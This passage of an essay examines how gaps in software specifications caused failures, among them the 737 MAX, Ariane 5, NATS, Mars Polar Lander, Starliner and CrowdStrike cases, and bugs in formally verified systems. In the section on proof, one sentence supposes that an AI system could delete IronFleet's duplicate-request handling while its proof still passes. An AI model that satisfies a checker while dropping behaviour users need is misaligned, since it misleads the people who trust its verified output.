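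A specification can also pass Leveson's rules without settling what people want, because the clause "in all other cases, do nothing" makes its conditions together cover every state. Wilson and Black's batch reactor had a rule to hold all the controls still after any fault. The rule was complete in this sense but wrong just after the catalyst went in. Leveson's altimeter example has a milder version of the problem. If a broken altimeter sends −3,000 feet but still reports a normal status, the switch treats the reading as −20 feet and may turn the device on.

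Leveson makes clear that her robustness rules guarantee that the software always has some response, but not that the writer has recorded every assumption about the environment. She notes that specifications often lack assumptions about timing and load in particular, and relies on the other criteria to bring out at least those that every system needs.

About a third of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied involved a situation the developers had not foreseen, rather than carelessness alone. In one, a computer with damaged memory was reading files from a storage system. Almost every block of data failed the computer's integrity check, so it reported those blocks as corrupt, although the stored data were fine. The storage system's central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as permanently lost, which cut off every other user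 from them.

Those reports were false, but each was in range, on time, complete and of a kind the server expected. A false message that looks normal is the hardest abnormal input to specify for, because the software cannot recognise it from the input alone. NASA's software handbook lists a related fault, a sensor stuck at some value, alongside late data and overloaded communication links. A stuck sensor can keep sending an ordinary number. To detect a false but ordinary reading, the software needs something to compare it with, such as a second sensor, a physical limit on how fast the value can change, or the effect of its own last command.

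### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliners crashed after software acted on a reading of this sort. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same model crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa.

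Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and an aircraft stalls if it is too high. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that, during development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement.

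MCAS took its reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. The Indonesian investigators concluded that this left it vulnerable to a wrong reading, and DW reports that they also found that sensors on the Lion Air jet had been improperly calibrated during maintenance. A badly calibrated sensor still sends readings on time, and those readings can be plausible for a real flight. Leveson's altitude switch had three altimeters and a rule for when they disagreed, but MCAS used only one source, so its specification could not include such a rule.

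Boeing decided not to examine this fault more closely because of a hazard assessment, in which engineers grade how serious each possible malfunction would be. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major". AirInsight quotes the investigators' conclusion that this grade did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure.

The grade depended on what the pilots would do, because the crew was in effect the specified response to bad data. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also not examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated in error. In the Ethiopian crash,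 SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four nose-down movements that the crew did not command, the last of which they did not recover from.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined these assumptions in a separate report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the Ethiopian flight, a single faulty sensor triggered both MCAS and the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column. The shaker started just after take-off and did not stop. The pilots had to work out which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. KALW (2019) quotes the board's finding that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had evaluated how the combined alerts might affect that choice.

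Boeing's engineers explicitly assumed a three-second response, which turned out to be wrong. They also omitted repeated activation and the effect of several alarms at once, so their assessment covered an easier emergency than the one the crews faced.

The plain-English checklist might have caught part of this. Its questions on range and timeouts would not have flagged a believable reading that arrived on time. Another question is whether the specification compares the actual effects of the system's outputs with the predicted ones. Applied to MCAS, it would have led a reviewer to ask what should happen if the system pushed the nose down and the measured angle stayed high. The last question, on single points of failure, is also relevant, but it is worded for inputs that fail to arrive, so a reviewer would have had to extend it to inputs that arrive but are false.

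The Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines at the time but still incorrect, DW reports. The NTSB therefore addressed its seven recommendations to the FAA, which was still using the same process to certify other aircraft.

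## Assumptions about the world outside the system

Boeing's engineers wrote down their assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, so investigators could find and question it. Specification writers never record many of the other facts their systems depend on, because a fact that holds every day during drafting gives them no reason to think of it. The system still works, and it passes its tests because engineers run them under the same conditions. The gap appears when someone moves the system, reuses part of it in a new product, or changes something around it. In Zave and Jackson's relation, E, S ⊢ R, the specification S has not changed, but part of E is no longer true, so R no longer follows.

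### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design and software were practically unchanged from Ariane 4.

Before launch, part of that software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. It assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On both rockets it still ran for about 40 seconds of flight. This feature was designed for earlier Ariane models, in case the ground team halted the countdown in the last few seconds. A fresh alignment would then take 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close. Keeping the function running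 avoided this by giving the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

The failure then went as follows:

1. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, the alignment function calculated a rising value called horizontal bias, or BH.
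2. The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. BH was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required the unit to report any such error and stop its processor. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit, which had identical software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed. The main computer treated these as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
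5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, which tore it apart.

The engineers had considered this kind of error. They wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its maximum workload, so they did not protect every conversion. They identified seven variables that could cause an error and added protection for four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

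That conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, where BH cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight and the margin is adequate. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also found that the designers had reached their conclusion about Ariane 4 without fully understanding what values BH could take after lift-off.

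The case fits the relation between the three descriptions:

- R: the unit supplies correct data on the rocket's orientation throughout the flight.
- S: the unit converts BH to a 16-bit integer and stops on any error.
- E: BH stays at or below 32,767 for as long as the alignment function runs.

The engineers relied on a fact about Ariane 4's flight path but did not record their justification in the source code. The board says the volume of project documents hid this assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this.

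A single sentence in the specification could have exposed the problem, for example "The unit must work throughout the Ariane 5 countdown and along the attached Ariane 5 trajectory." The specification contained no Ariane 5 trajectory data, and the board gives this as the main reason nobody tested the unit under those conditions. Engineers could have run such a test by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, and the board concluded that this would have revealed the failure. The supplier could also have stated the largest BH that the unit could tolerate. The board wanted such statements of limits to be mandatory for all mission-critical equipment.

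The project partners jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. This still counts as an omission here, because they wanted the unit to work on that trajectory. Later tests did not make up for it. In 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units in its full flight simulations, partly because it considered the real ones fully qualified by their own separate tests.

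### Why reuse produces omissions

An engineer who reuses software can read what it does, but usually not the assumptions it depends on. Past success makes those assumptions easier to overlook. Ariane 4's successful flights showed only that the unit was reliable on trajectories like Ariane 4's, though they seemed to show that it was reliable in general.

*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (Leveson) compares five accidents, including Ariane 5, and lists reuse without a suitable safety analysis among the recurring factors. It also describes the 1999 launch of a Milstar satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had found that a filter on the rocket's roll data was no longer needed, but the project kept it for consistency between flights. An engineer later entered a wrong constant for the filter, which set the roll data to zero, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. The wrong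 constant would have done no harm if the project had removed the filter.

Moving unchanged software to a new rocket is a change, and the Ariane 5 project did not review the move as thoroughly as it would presumably have reviewed new code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board supposed that the project had reasoned that proven software was best left alone. That instinct is reasonable, because changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents in HSE's count.

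### A units error and a line on the map

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter involved a different sort of assumption, one that was written down. The spacecraft approached Mars too low on 23 September 1999, and NASA never regained contact. Ground software had reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required metric units, but the programmers failed to follow it, and the navigators assumed that the data complied. The investigators found no sign of an end-to-end test that would have caught the mismatch.

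The navigators also assumed that the orbiter would resemble an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were asymmetrical, so pressure from sunlight tended to turn the craft, and its thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Each extra firing added to the units error. Other engineers had planned to cancel the effect of the sunlight by flipping the craft every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

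The F-22's failure near the International Date Line may have come from an assumption that longitude changes smoothly. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reports that the fighters turned back to Hawaii on 11 February 2007, during their first overseas deployment, because of a fault in their navigation software. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the trigger was the jump in longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not the change of date. If a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, an aircraft crossing that line appears to move almost 360 degrees instantly. The assumption of smooth change would have held on the way from the squadron's base in Virginia to Hawaii.

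That explanation is unconfirmed. The claim that the systems crashed at the date line came from a retired general speaking on CNN. When FlightGlobal asked, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem involving the navigation system. Time reports that Lockheed Martin had a patch ready within 48 hours, so the repair was probably small.

### Two waypoints called DVL

On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the United Kingdom. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and likely cost a total of £75 million to £100 million.

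The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An airline describes a route partly as a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adds more waypoints and sends both the original plan and the longer list to NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control over the UK. To extract the part of the route in UK airspace, NATS's software finds the entry and exit points in the longer list and looks for them in the original plan.

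The software found the entry point, APSOV, in both plans. The exit point, SITET, was missing from the original plan, as the rules allow, so the software tried the next waypoint beyond the border, ETRAT, which was also missing. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained a DVL, but that one meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

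The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It detected that this was impossible and shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down as well. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period.

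The program had no rule to ignore waypoints that came before the point of entry. NATS knew that waypoint names are not unique, even though the omission looks like an unwritten assumption that they are. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another. International standards require waypoints with the same name to be far apart. This helps a pilot or controller, who can see that a point on another continent is the wrong one, but it did not help a program that searched the whole plan by name.

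NATS had covered duplicate names in a design document, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, acknowledged that its programmers missed the rule when they wrote the code. NATS concedes in its report that the detailed steps in that document were "not fully formalised as requirements in their own right". The formal requirement was only that the system work out the UK route from the entry and exit points. The rule was therefore written down, but not as a separate item that somebody had to check. NATS argues that the combination of circumstances was too hard to predict to be included in the formal tests. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel disagreed, because it expected the supplier and NATS to test a function that NATS had asked for.

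In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have handled the flight plan without failing. That version also lacked the rule about the entry point, but it had a separate check that would have flagged the route as invalid, passed the plan to staff and let the software continue processing the others. The supplier largely rewrote the software in 2021 to suit a reorganisation of airspace, and the new version did not include the check. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have asked the supplier to keep it.

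This finding also weakens NATS's argument that the circumstances were rare. NATS reasoned that no such plan could have arrived before, because the software had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without both systems failing. But such a plan would not have caused a failure until the 2021 rewrite, so only the record since then is evidence that such plans are rare.

NATS and the Ariane project had both relied on a backup that ran the same software as the primary. Such a backup protects against a broken component, because two separate components seldom break at once, but not against a design error, because both copies fail in the same way when they receive the same data. The supplier agreed in hindsight that the design should have kept the problem flight plan from reaching the backup. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many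 were affected. The panel still thought the system should have been able to set the problem plan aside.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

Some engineers go further than testing and prove that a program is correct. In formal verification, they write the specification in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems built this way. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent with one another even when some of them crash or messages go astray. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in step across machines, and Chapar stores data on several machines. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

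| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol (the rules by which the machines agree) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 11 bugs in the first row all came from a mismatch between the verified program's assumptions and the behavior of the surrounding code or libraries. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers messages reliably, but Chapar's servers communicated through UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, and if an update was lost, users of the receiving server never saw it. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and that a crash could not leave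 an entry on disk half-written. Both assumptions were false, and either error could crash the server.

One Verdi bug appeared in code generated from the verified program itself. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the program ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use, so the crash did not contradict it.

The clearest omission was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, and the altered program still passed verification. If a client asked the altered server to add one to a counter, the server could add two.

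IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug. They said they knew about the gap, that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, and that the application running on IronFleet could handle duplicates. They added a comment to the source code clarifying this. If their users understood that, the omission was deliberate and harmless. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect exactly-once execution and would give wrong results without it. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute because it is about what users want.

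### What proof does and does not remove

Proof did remove a serious class of error. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol mistakes in the three verified systems and found none. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they found 12. The two groups differ too much in size, features and use to compare the counts directly, but finding none in the verified systems is still meaningful because protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to program correctly.

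Proof can also reveal some assumptions, because a deduction fails if it lacks a premise. To prove that the conversion of BH could never cause an error, Ariane's engineers would have had to write down a premise about the rocket's horizontal velocity. A reader could then have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory. But somebody would still have had to make that comparison. Chapar's developers stated the communication properties that their proof needed, and the network code did not provide them. The Mars navigators similarly relied on a written requirement that nobody had checked against the data.

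A proof does not fix omissions in the specification. Antithesis, a software-testing company, argues that code written by people or language models is only as solid as its writer's assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but IronFleet supports the point. An AI system told to simplify the IronFleet server while keeping its proof valid could delete the handling of duplicate requests, and the proof checker would accept the result.

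Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling pieces of code at random and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the disabled code did something that the specification never required. The tool rediscovered the IronFleet gap, although for one of the three functions they tested it needed 8,015 attempts on average. It works only where a programmer has already supplied what the specification lacks. If neither the specification nor the program deals with a condition, such as duplicate waypoints in a system whose formal requirements had no rule about them, there is no code to disable.

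## Start-up, timing and interactions between parts

A system can also fail because its own parts act at the same time or in the wrong order. Specification writers usually describe one function at a time and picture it already running. The clause for a heater gives the temperature it must hold, but seldom covers what the heater does in the first second after power returns, whether it may switch on while a motor is starting, or what happens if its controller restarts halfway through a command. These situations don't belong to any one clause, so often nobody has the job of describing them.

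The number of such situations grows much faster than the number of functions. Suppose a spacecraft has ten functions, such as heating, navigation and radio, and its specification has a clause for each. Any two functions might affect each other, so there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs to consider. If each function can be off, starting or running, each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states, which makes 405 in all. With 20 functions, the specification has twice as many clauses but more than four times as many combinations, 1,710. This count leaves out the order of events, since two functions that both end up running could have started in either order.

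Most of the 405 combinations are harmless, but a writer can't know which ones matter without considering them. In most of the five spacecraft accidents that Leveson compared, each part did what its specification required, and the accident resulted from how the parts behaved together.

### What spacecraft teams discovered late

Ten years after her study of errors on Voyager and Galileo, Lutz looked at requirements that engineers discovered only during spacecraft testing or flight. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) draws on two sets of anomaly reports, which staff file whenever a system behaves unexpectedly, whether or not the behavior is a defect. One set contains 326 reports from testing the Mars Exploration Rovers. The other contains the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight, including Galileo, Cassini, Mars Climate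 Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander.

Lutz and her colleague Inés Mikulski each classified every report and then settled their disagreements together. They recorded when the anomaly occurred, what triggered it, what the project changed in response and what type of change it was. In 65 of the testing reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%), somebody had learned something new about the requirements, in one of four ways:

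| What came to light | What the project changed | Testing | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | Software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction between requirements | Operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding of a requirement | Documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding of a requirement | Nothing | 22 | 4 |

Only the first two rows contain omissions in the sense used here. Together they total 38 testing reports (12%) and 18 flight reports (10%). *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) extended the testing set to 463 reports, and the pattern held. The four testing counts became 46, 3, 5 and 26.

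The missing requirements found in testing often concerned timing or initial states, and most often came from subtle dependencies between software components or between software and hardware. One requirement was for a component to wait in its initial state until a motor had finished its first move. Another was to switch a reset driver back on during a reboot. In an off-nominal scenario, the software behaved correctly only if certain interfaces were temporarily disabled. Lutz and Mikulski describe "many" of the 35 cases this way but give no count.

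Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* describes the origin of each of the 11 software requirements discovered in flight. Seven followed rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily prevented one spacecraft from working out its position. The other four made up for failed or limited hardware, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned.

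It makes sense that the two phases expose different gaps. Engineers start and restart a system many times during testing, often with parts that have never run together before, so an unspecified initial state soon causes trouble. They are less likely to encounter a rare event or a part that has worn out after years in space.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, though. One of the seven rare events was a timing problem, in which software requested data just as they became unavailable and several components lost synchronization. The seven interactions that projects handled through new procedures also weaken the contrast. In one, two streams of data sent at once caused a problem. In another, software loaded too early into memory that was still in use made a spacecraft perform a manoeuvre twice. Some interaction gaps therefore remained after testing, but perhaps only those that needed an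 unusual coincidence to appear.

The comparison also has a weakness that Lutz and Mikulski partly acknowledge. All the testing reports came from one project, and the flight reports came from seven others. The flight set contains only critical reports, while the testing set includes all reports because few of them had a criticality rating. Some of the difference between the phases could come from differences between the projects or between serious and minor problems.

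Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that all 11 software changes in flight were additions rather than corrections to wrong requirements. The missing requirements involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances, and they found it difficult to see how a better requirements process could readily have caught them before launch. They still recommended thorough analysis of hazards and fault scenarios, because seven of the 11 changes followed rare events and the consequences were serious.

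### Correct behaviour that surprises its operators

The last two rows of the table cover 27 testing reports and seven flight reports in which the software did what its requirements said but still surprised people. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but they executed when the component rebooted. Another tester reset a counter and saw no change in the reading, because the channel reported the highest value the counter had reached. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it.

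These requirements had reasons; the fault-protection software, for instance, needed the counter's worst value over a period. The specification included the behaviour, so these reports are not omissions, and counting them as such would nearly double the testing total. But they do show where a specification and its users' expectations differ, and several again involve restarts, resets and changes of mode.

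Lutz and Mikulski call testing a "crystal ball" because behaviour that confuses a tester may later confuse an operator. A project that closes a report of such confusion because the software was right loses a warning. The late commands, for example, required no change to the software, but an operator who wrongly believed that a command had been rejected could send others that conflicted with it.

### Mars Polar Lander

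NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 during its descent to Mars. According to the review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the software probably stopped the descent engines too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt usually triggered a brief false signal.

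The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it set a stored flag to record a touchdown. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always set the flag, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. Anything in between depended on when the signal began. The sequence for a leg whose false signal lasted long enough was:

| Moment | Sensor signal | Stored touchdown flag | Engine cutoff |
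|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts, before entry | No contact | False | Disabled |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Brief false contact | Becomes true | Disabled |
| Descent continues to 40 m | No contact | Stays true | Disabled |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact | Still true | Enabled, so the engines stop |

The lander would then have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). The software for the next lander, planned for 2001, had one extra line, which cleared the flag before each new check. When engineers unfolded that lander's legs twice under simulated Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a long enough false signal each time.

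The software checked the sensors at 40 metres and would ignore any that still signalled contact, which protected against a sensor stuck in the "on" position. Engineers tested that fault and the software handled it correctly, which gave them some confidence in the design. They did not test a signal that came and went. The false signal had ended by 40 metres, so the sensor passed the check, but the flag it had set remained true.

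### A requirement that did not reach the software

The project's system-level requirements, which JPL reproduces, included a sentence that could have prevented this. It barred the lander from acting on its touchdown sensors until it was 12 metres above the ground, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. When engineers derived the software specification from the system requirements, they carried over the other touchdown requirements but left this one out. The unit tests were meant to verify the software specification, so none of them covered the missing sentence.

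Even the original sentence was incomplete. It was meant to protect the engines from failed sensors and brief false signals, but it left out that purpose. A programmer could have read it as forbidding only an engine cutoff above 40 metres, which the software already prevented. Leveson notes that the investigators suggested a designer or reviewer who knew the reason for the requirement might have noticed that the requirement was missing.

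A second requirement made the gap dangerous. The system had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions. If it had started at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended. The early start was sensible, and it did harm only in combination with the unfolding legs and a flag that nobody cleared.

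A reviewer checking functions in pairs would have come to "the legs unfold while touchdown monitoring is on", which looks harmless to anyone who does not know that unfolding jolts the sensors. Mechanical engineers had seen an indication of the false signal in a test on 16 June 1997. Software engineers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. JPL thinks he would probably have known about the signal and could have told them.

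The project had another chance to catch the problem in June 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. An error in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. After technicians corrected the wiring, they pushed up on the footpads by hand, and the sensors registered a touchdown. This tested only the final state, a leg pressed against the ground. Nobody repeated the unfolding, which was the movement that caused the false signal.

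A laboratory accident eventually exposed the fault. During a test of the 2001 lander, an engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. He was surprised when the engines later shut down before touchdown.

Investigators also found a fault in the change from flight to surface operations. If no command arrived from Earth for a set time, the lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver. This logic worked on the way to Mars, but after landing the software skipped the rest of the routine until a new command arrived. If the receiver failed during the descent, no command could arrive and the routine would never make the switch, although a separate timed sequence would have done so in some cases. Engineers had run several tests that crossed from descent to surface operations, but they sent commands after the landing each time, which hid the problem.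 The project had asked for the switch, so this was a design error, and the omission was in testing. JPL recommended a detailed plan for testing every change from one mission phase to the next.

### Boeing Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule had a similar problem twenty years later. It took off without a crew on 20 December 2019, bound for the International Space Station. Its mission clock was meant to count from lift-off but was about 11 hours ahead. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) explains that the flight used this clock directly only to time the engine burn that would put the capsule into a stable orbit. When the capsule separated from its rocket, the software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed.

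The automated sequences that control the capsule's movement and direction were now out of step. Flight controllers sent commands for a manual burn, but intermittent communications kept them from fully synchronizing the sequences, and the capsule used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Dempsey and colleagues, NASA flight directors, write that each sequence behaved as expected, given that it had the wrong time. This part of the software lacked the cross-checks between sequences that other parts had.

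The clock was wrong because Starliner read the time from the rocket too early. NASA explains that the rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. Officials disagreed about whether this was an omission. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said the software lacked the requirement to wait for the terminal count, according to SpaceNews. NASA called it a coding error, and its programme manager, Kathy Lueders, blamed the way a requirement "had been implemented", as quoted in We Report Space's *Boeing to Review 1 Million Lines of Starliner Code* (2020). Both accounts could be true if the requirement existed at a higher level and never reached the software, as on Mars Polar Lander, but neither account confirms that this happened.

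Engineers found a second fault while the capsule was in orbit, and this one was more clearly an omission. Starliner has a crew module and a service module, which separate shortly before re-entry. The service module's controller needed one thruster map for when the modules were attached and another for after they separated. According to SpaceNews, Mulholland explained that the interface documents included only the first. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module. Engineers sent up corrected software about three hours before landing.

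Boeing had tested the mission in separate phases because a full run from launch to docking takes more than a day. The launch tests ended as soon as the capsule left the rocket. Mulholland said that a test continuing through the first burn would have revealed the clock error. Dividing the mission this way meant that tests ended at the transitions, where one phase depends on the state left by an earlier one.

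Two useful features can also conflict without any coding error. Starliner's controllers can cancel a step in an automated sequence, and the sequence can hold back commands until a particular event occurs. Dempsey and colleagues report that in a simulated return to Earth, controllers cancelled a step that a fault had made unusable. Later commands were waiting for the event tied to that step, so cancelling it made them run immediately. They began preparing the capsule for re-entry too early, and the controllers had to undo the changes by hand.

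### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). The cause was a mismatch between two parts of its software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to February of that year, when the company added a feature to detect a new kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that supplied them provided only 20.

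The mismatch did no harm for months. CrowdStrike sends out detection rules separately from the program that applies them, and every rule for this feature had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program didn't need to read the missing one. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a particular value there. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and crashed. Because it ran inside the core of the operating system, it crashed the whole computer.

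CrowdStrike had several checks in place, but none tested whether the program actually received a 21st value. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the first rules released to customers. A separate validation tool examined the new rule before release, but it assumed, based on the definition, that the program would receive 21 values. The program itself did not check whether an item existed before reading it.

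The mismatch resembles the units error on Mars Climate Orbiter, because the definition was written down and the code did not follow it. The omissions were a build-time check comparing the two counts and a response to a missing value, which is one of the abnormal inputs on Leveson's list. The faulty state also required both 20 inputs and a rule that used the 21st, and only the first condition had occurred during months of successful operation.

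CrowdStrike responded by comparing the counts automatically, adding the missing check to the program and testing every field with a non-wildcard value. These measures address the combination that failed and others like it. The company also began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and watching for crashes before going further. Staged release can limit the damage from a combination nobody anticipated, but it requires many copies of a system and the ability to withdraw an update. The Mars Polar Lander team couldn't use it because they had only one spacecraft and one landing.

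## People, side effects and prohibitions nobody wrote down

Mars Polar Lander and the CrowdStrike update failed at their jobs, so their owners soon knew something was wrong. A system can also harm people while doing its job. The fourth kind of omission is leaving out conditions about bystanders, operators and maintainers, about damage done while achieving the goal, and about qualities such as security, privacy and accessibility.

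Suppose a clinic orders a system for booking appointments, and the specification doesn't mention cancellations. The first patient who tries to cancel will discover this missing goal, something people wanted the system to do. The specification might also omit a rule against showing one patient's appointments to another, because the rule seemed obvious. This is an unstated prohibition, and the gap may go unnoticed for years.

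A test of the wanted function passes even if the system violates the prohibition. The tester books an appointment, sees it on the screen and moves on. To find the leak, the tester would have to try something that no patient should do, such as typing another patient's number into the page's address. No number of successful bookings shows that the system never discloses another patient's record. Checking the written requirements doesn't help either, because they don't include the prohibition.

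The same condition can often be written as a goal ("keep records confidential") or a prohibition ("do not disclose records"). In practice, it matters more whether ordinary use would reveal that the condition is missing, which depends on who the users are. The first blind visitor to a website would immediately find that its images have no text descriptions, but sighted testers could use the site every day without noticing.

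### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the driving software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
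|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
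| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along it. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she walked across the road.

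The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's engineers presumably wanted the car to avoid people wherever they crossed, so this was an omission, based on the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks.

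At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was still about 243 feet away. A rough calculation from the recorded speed and the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

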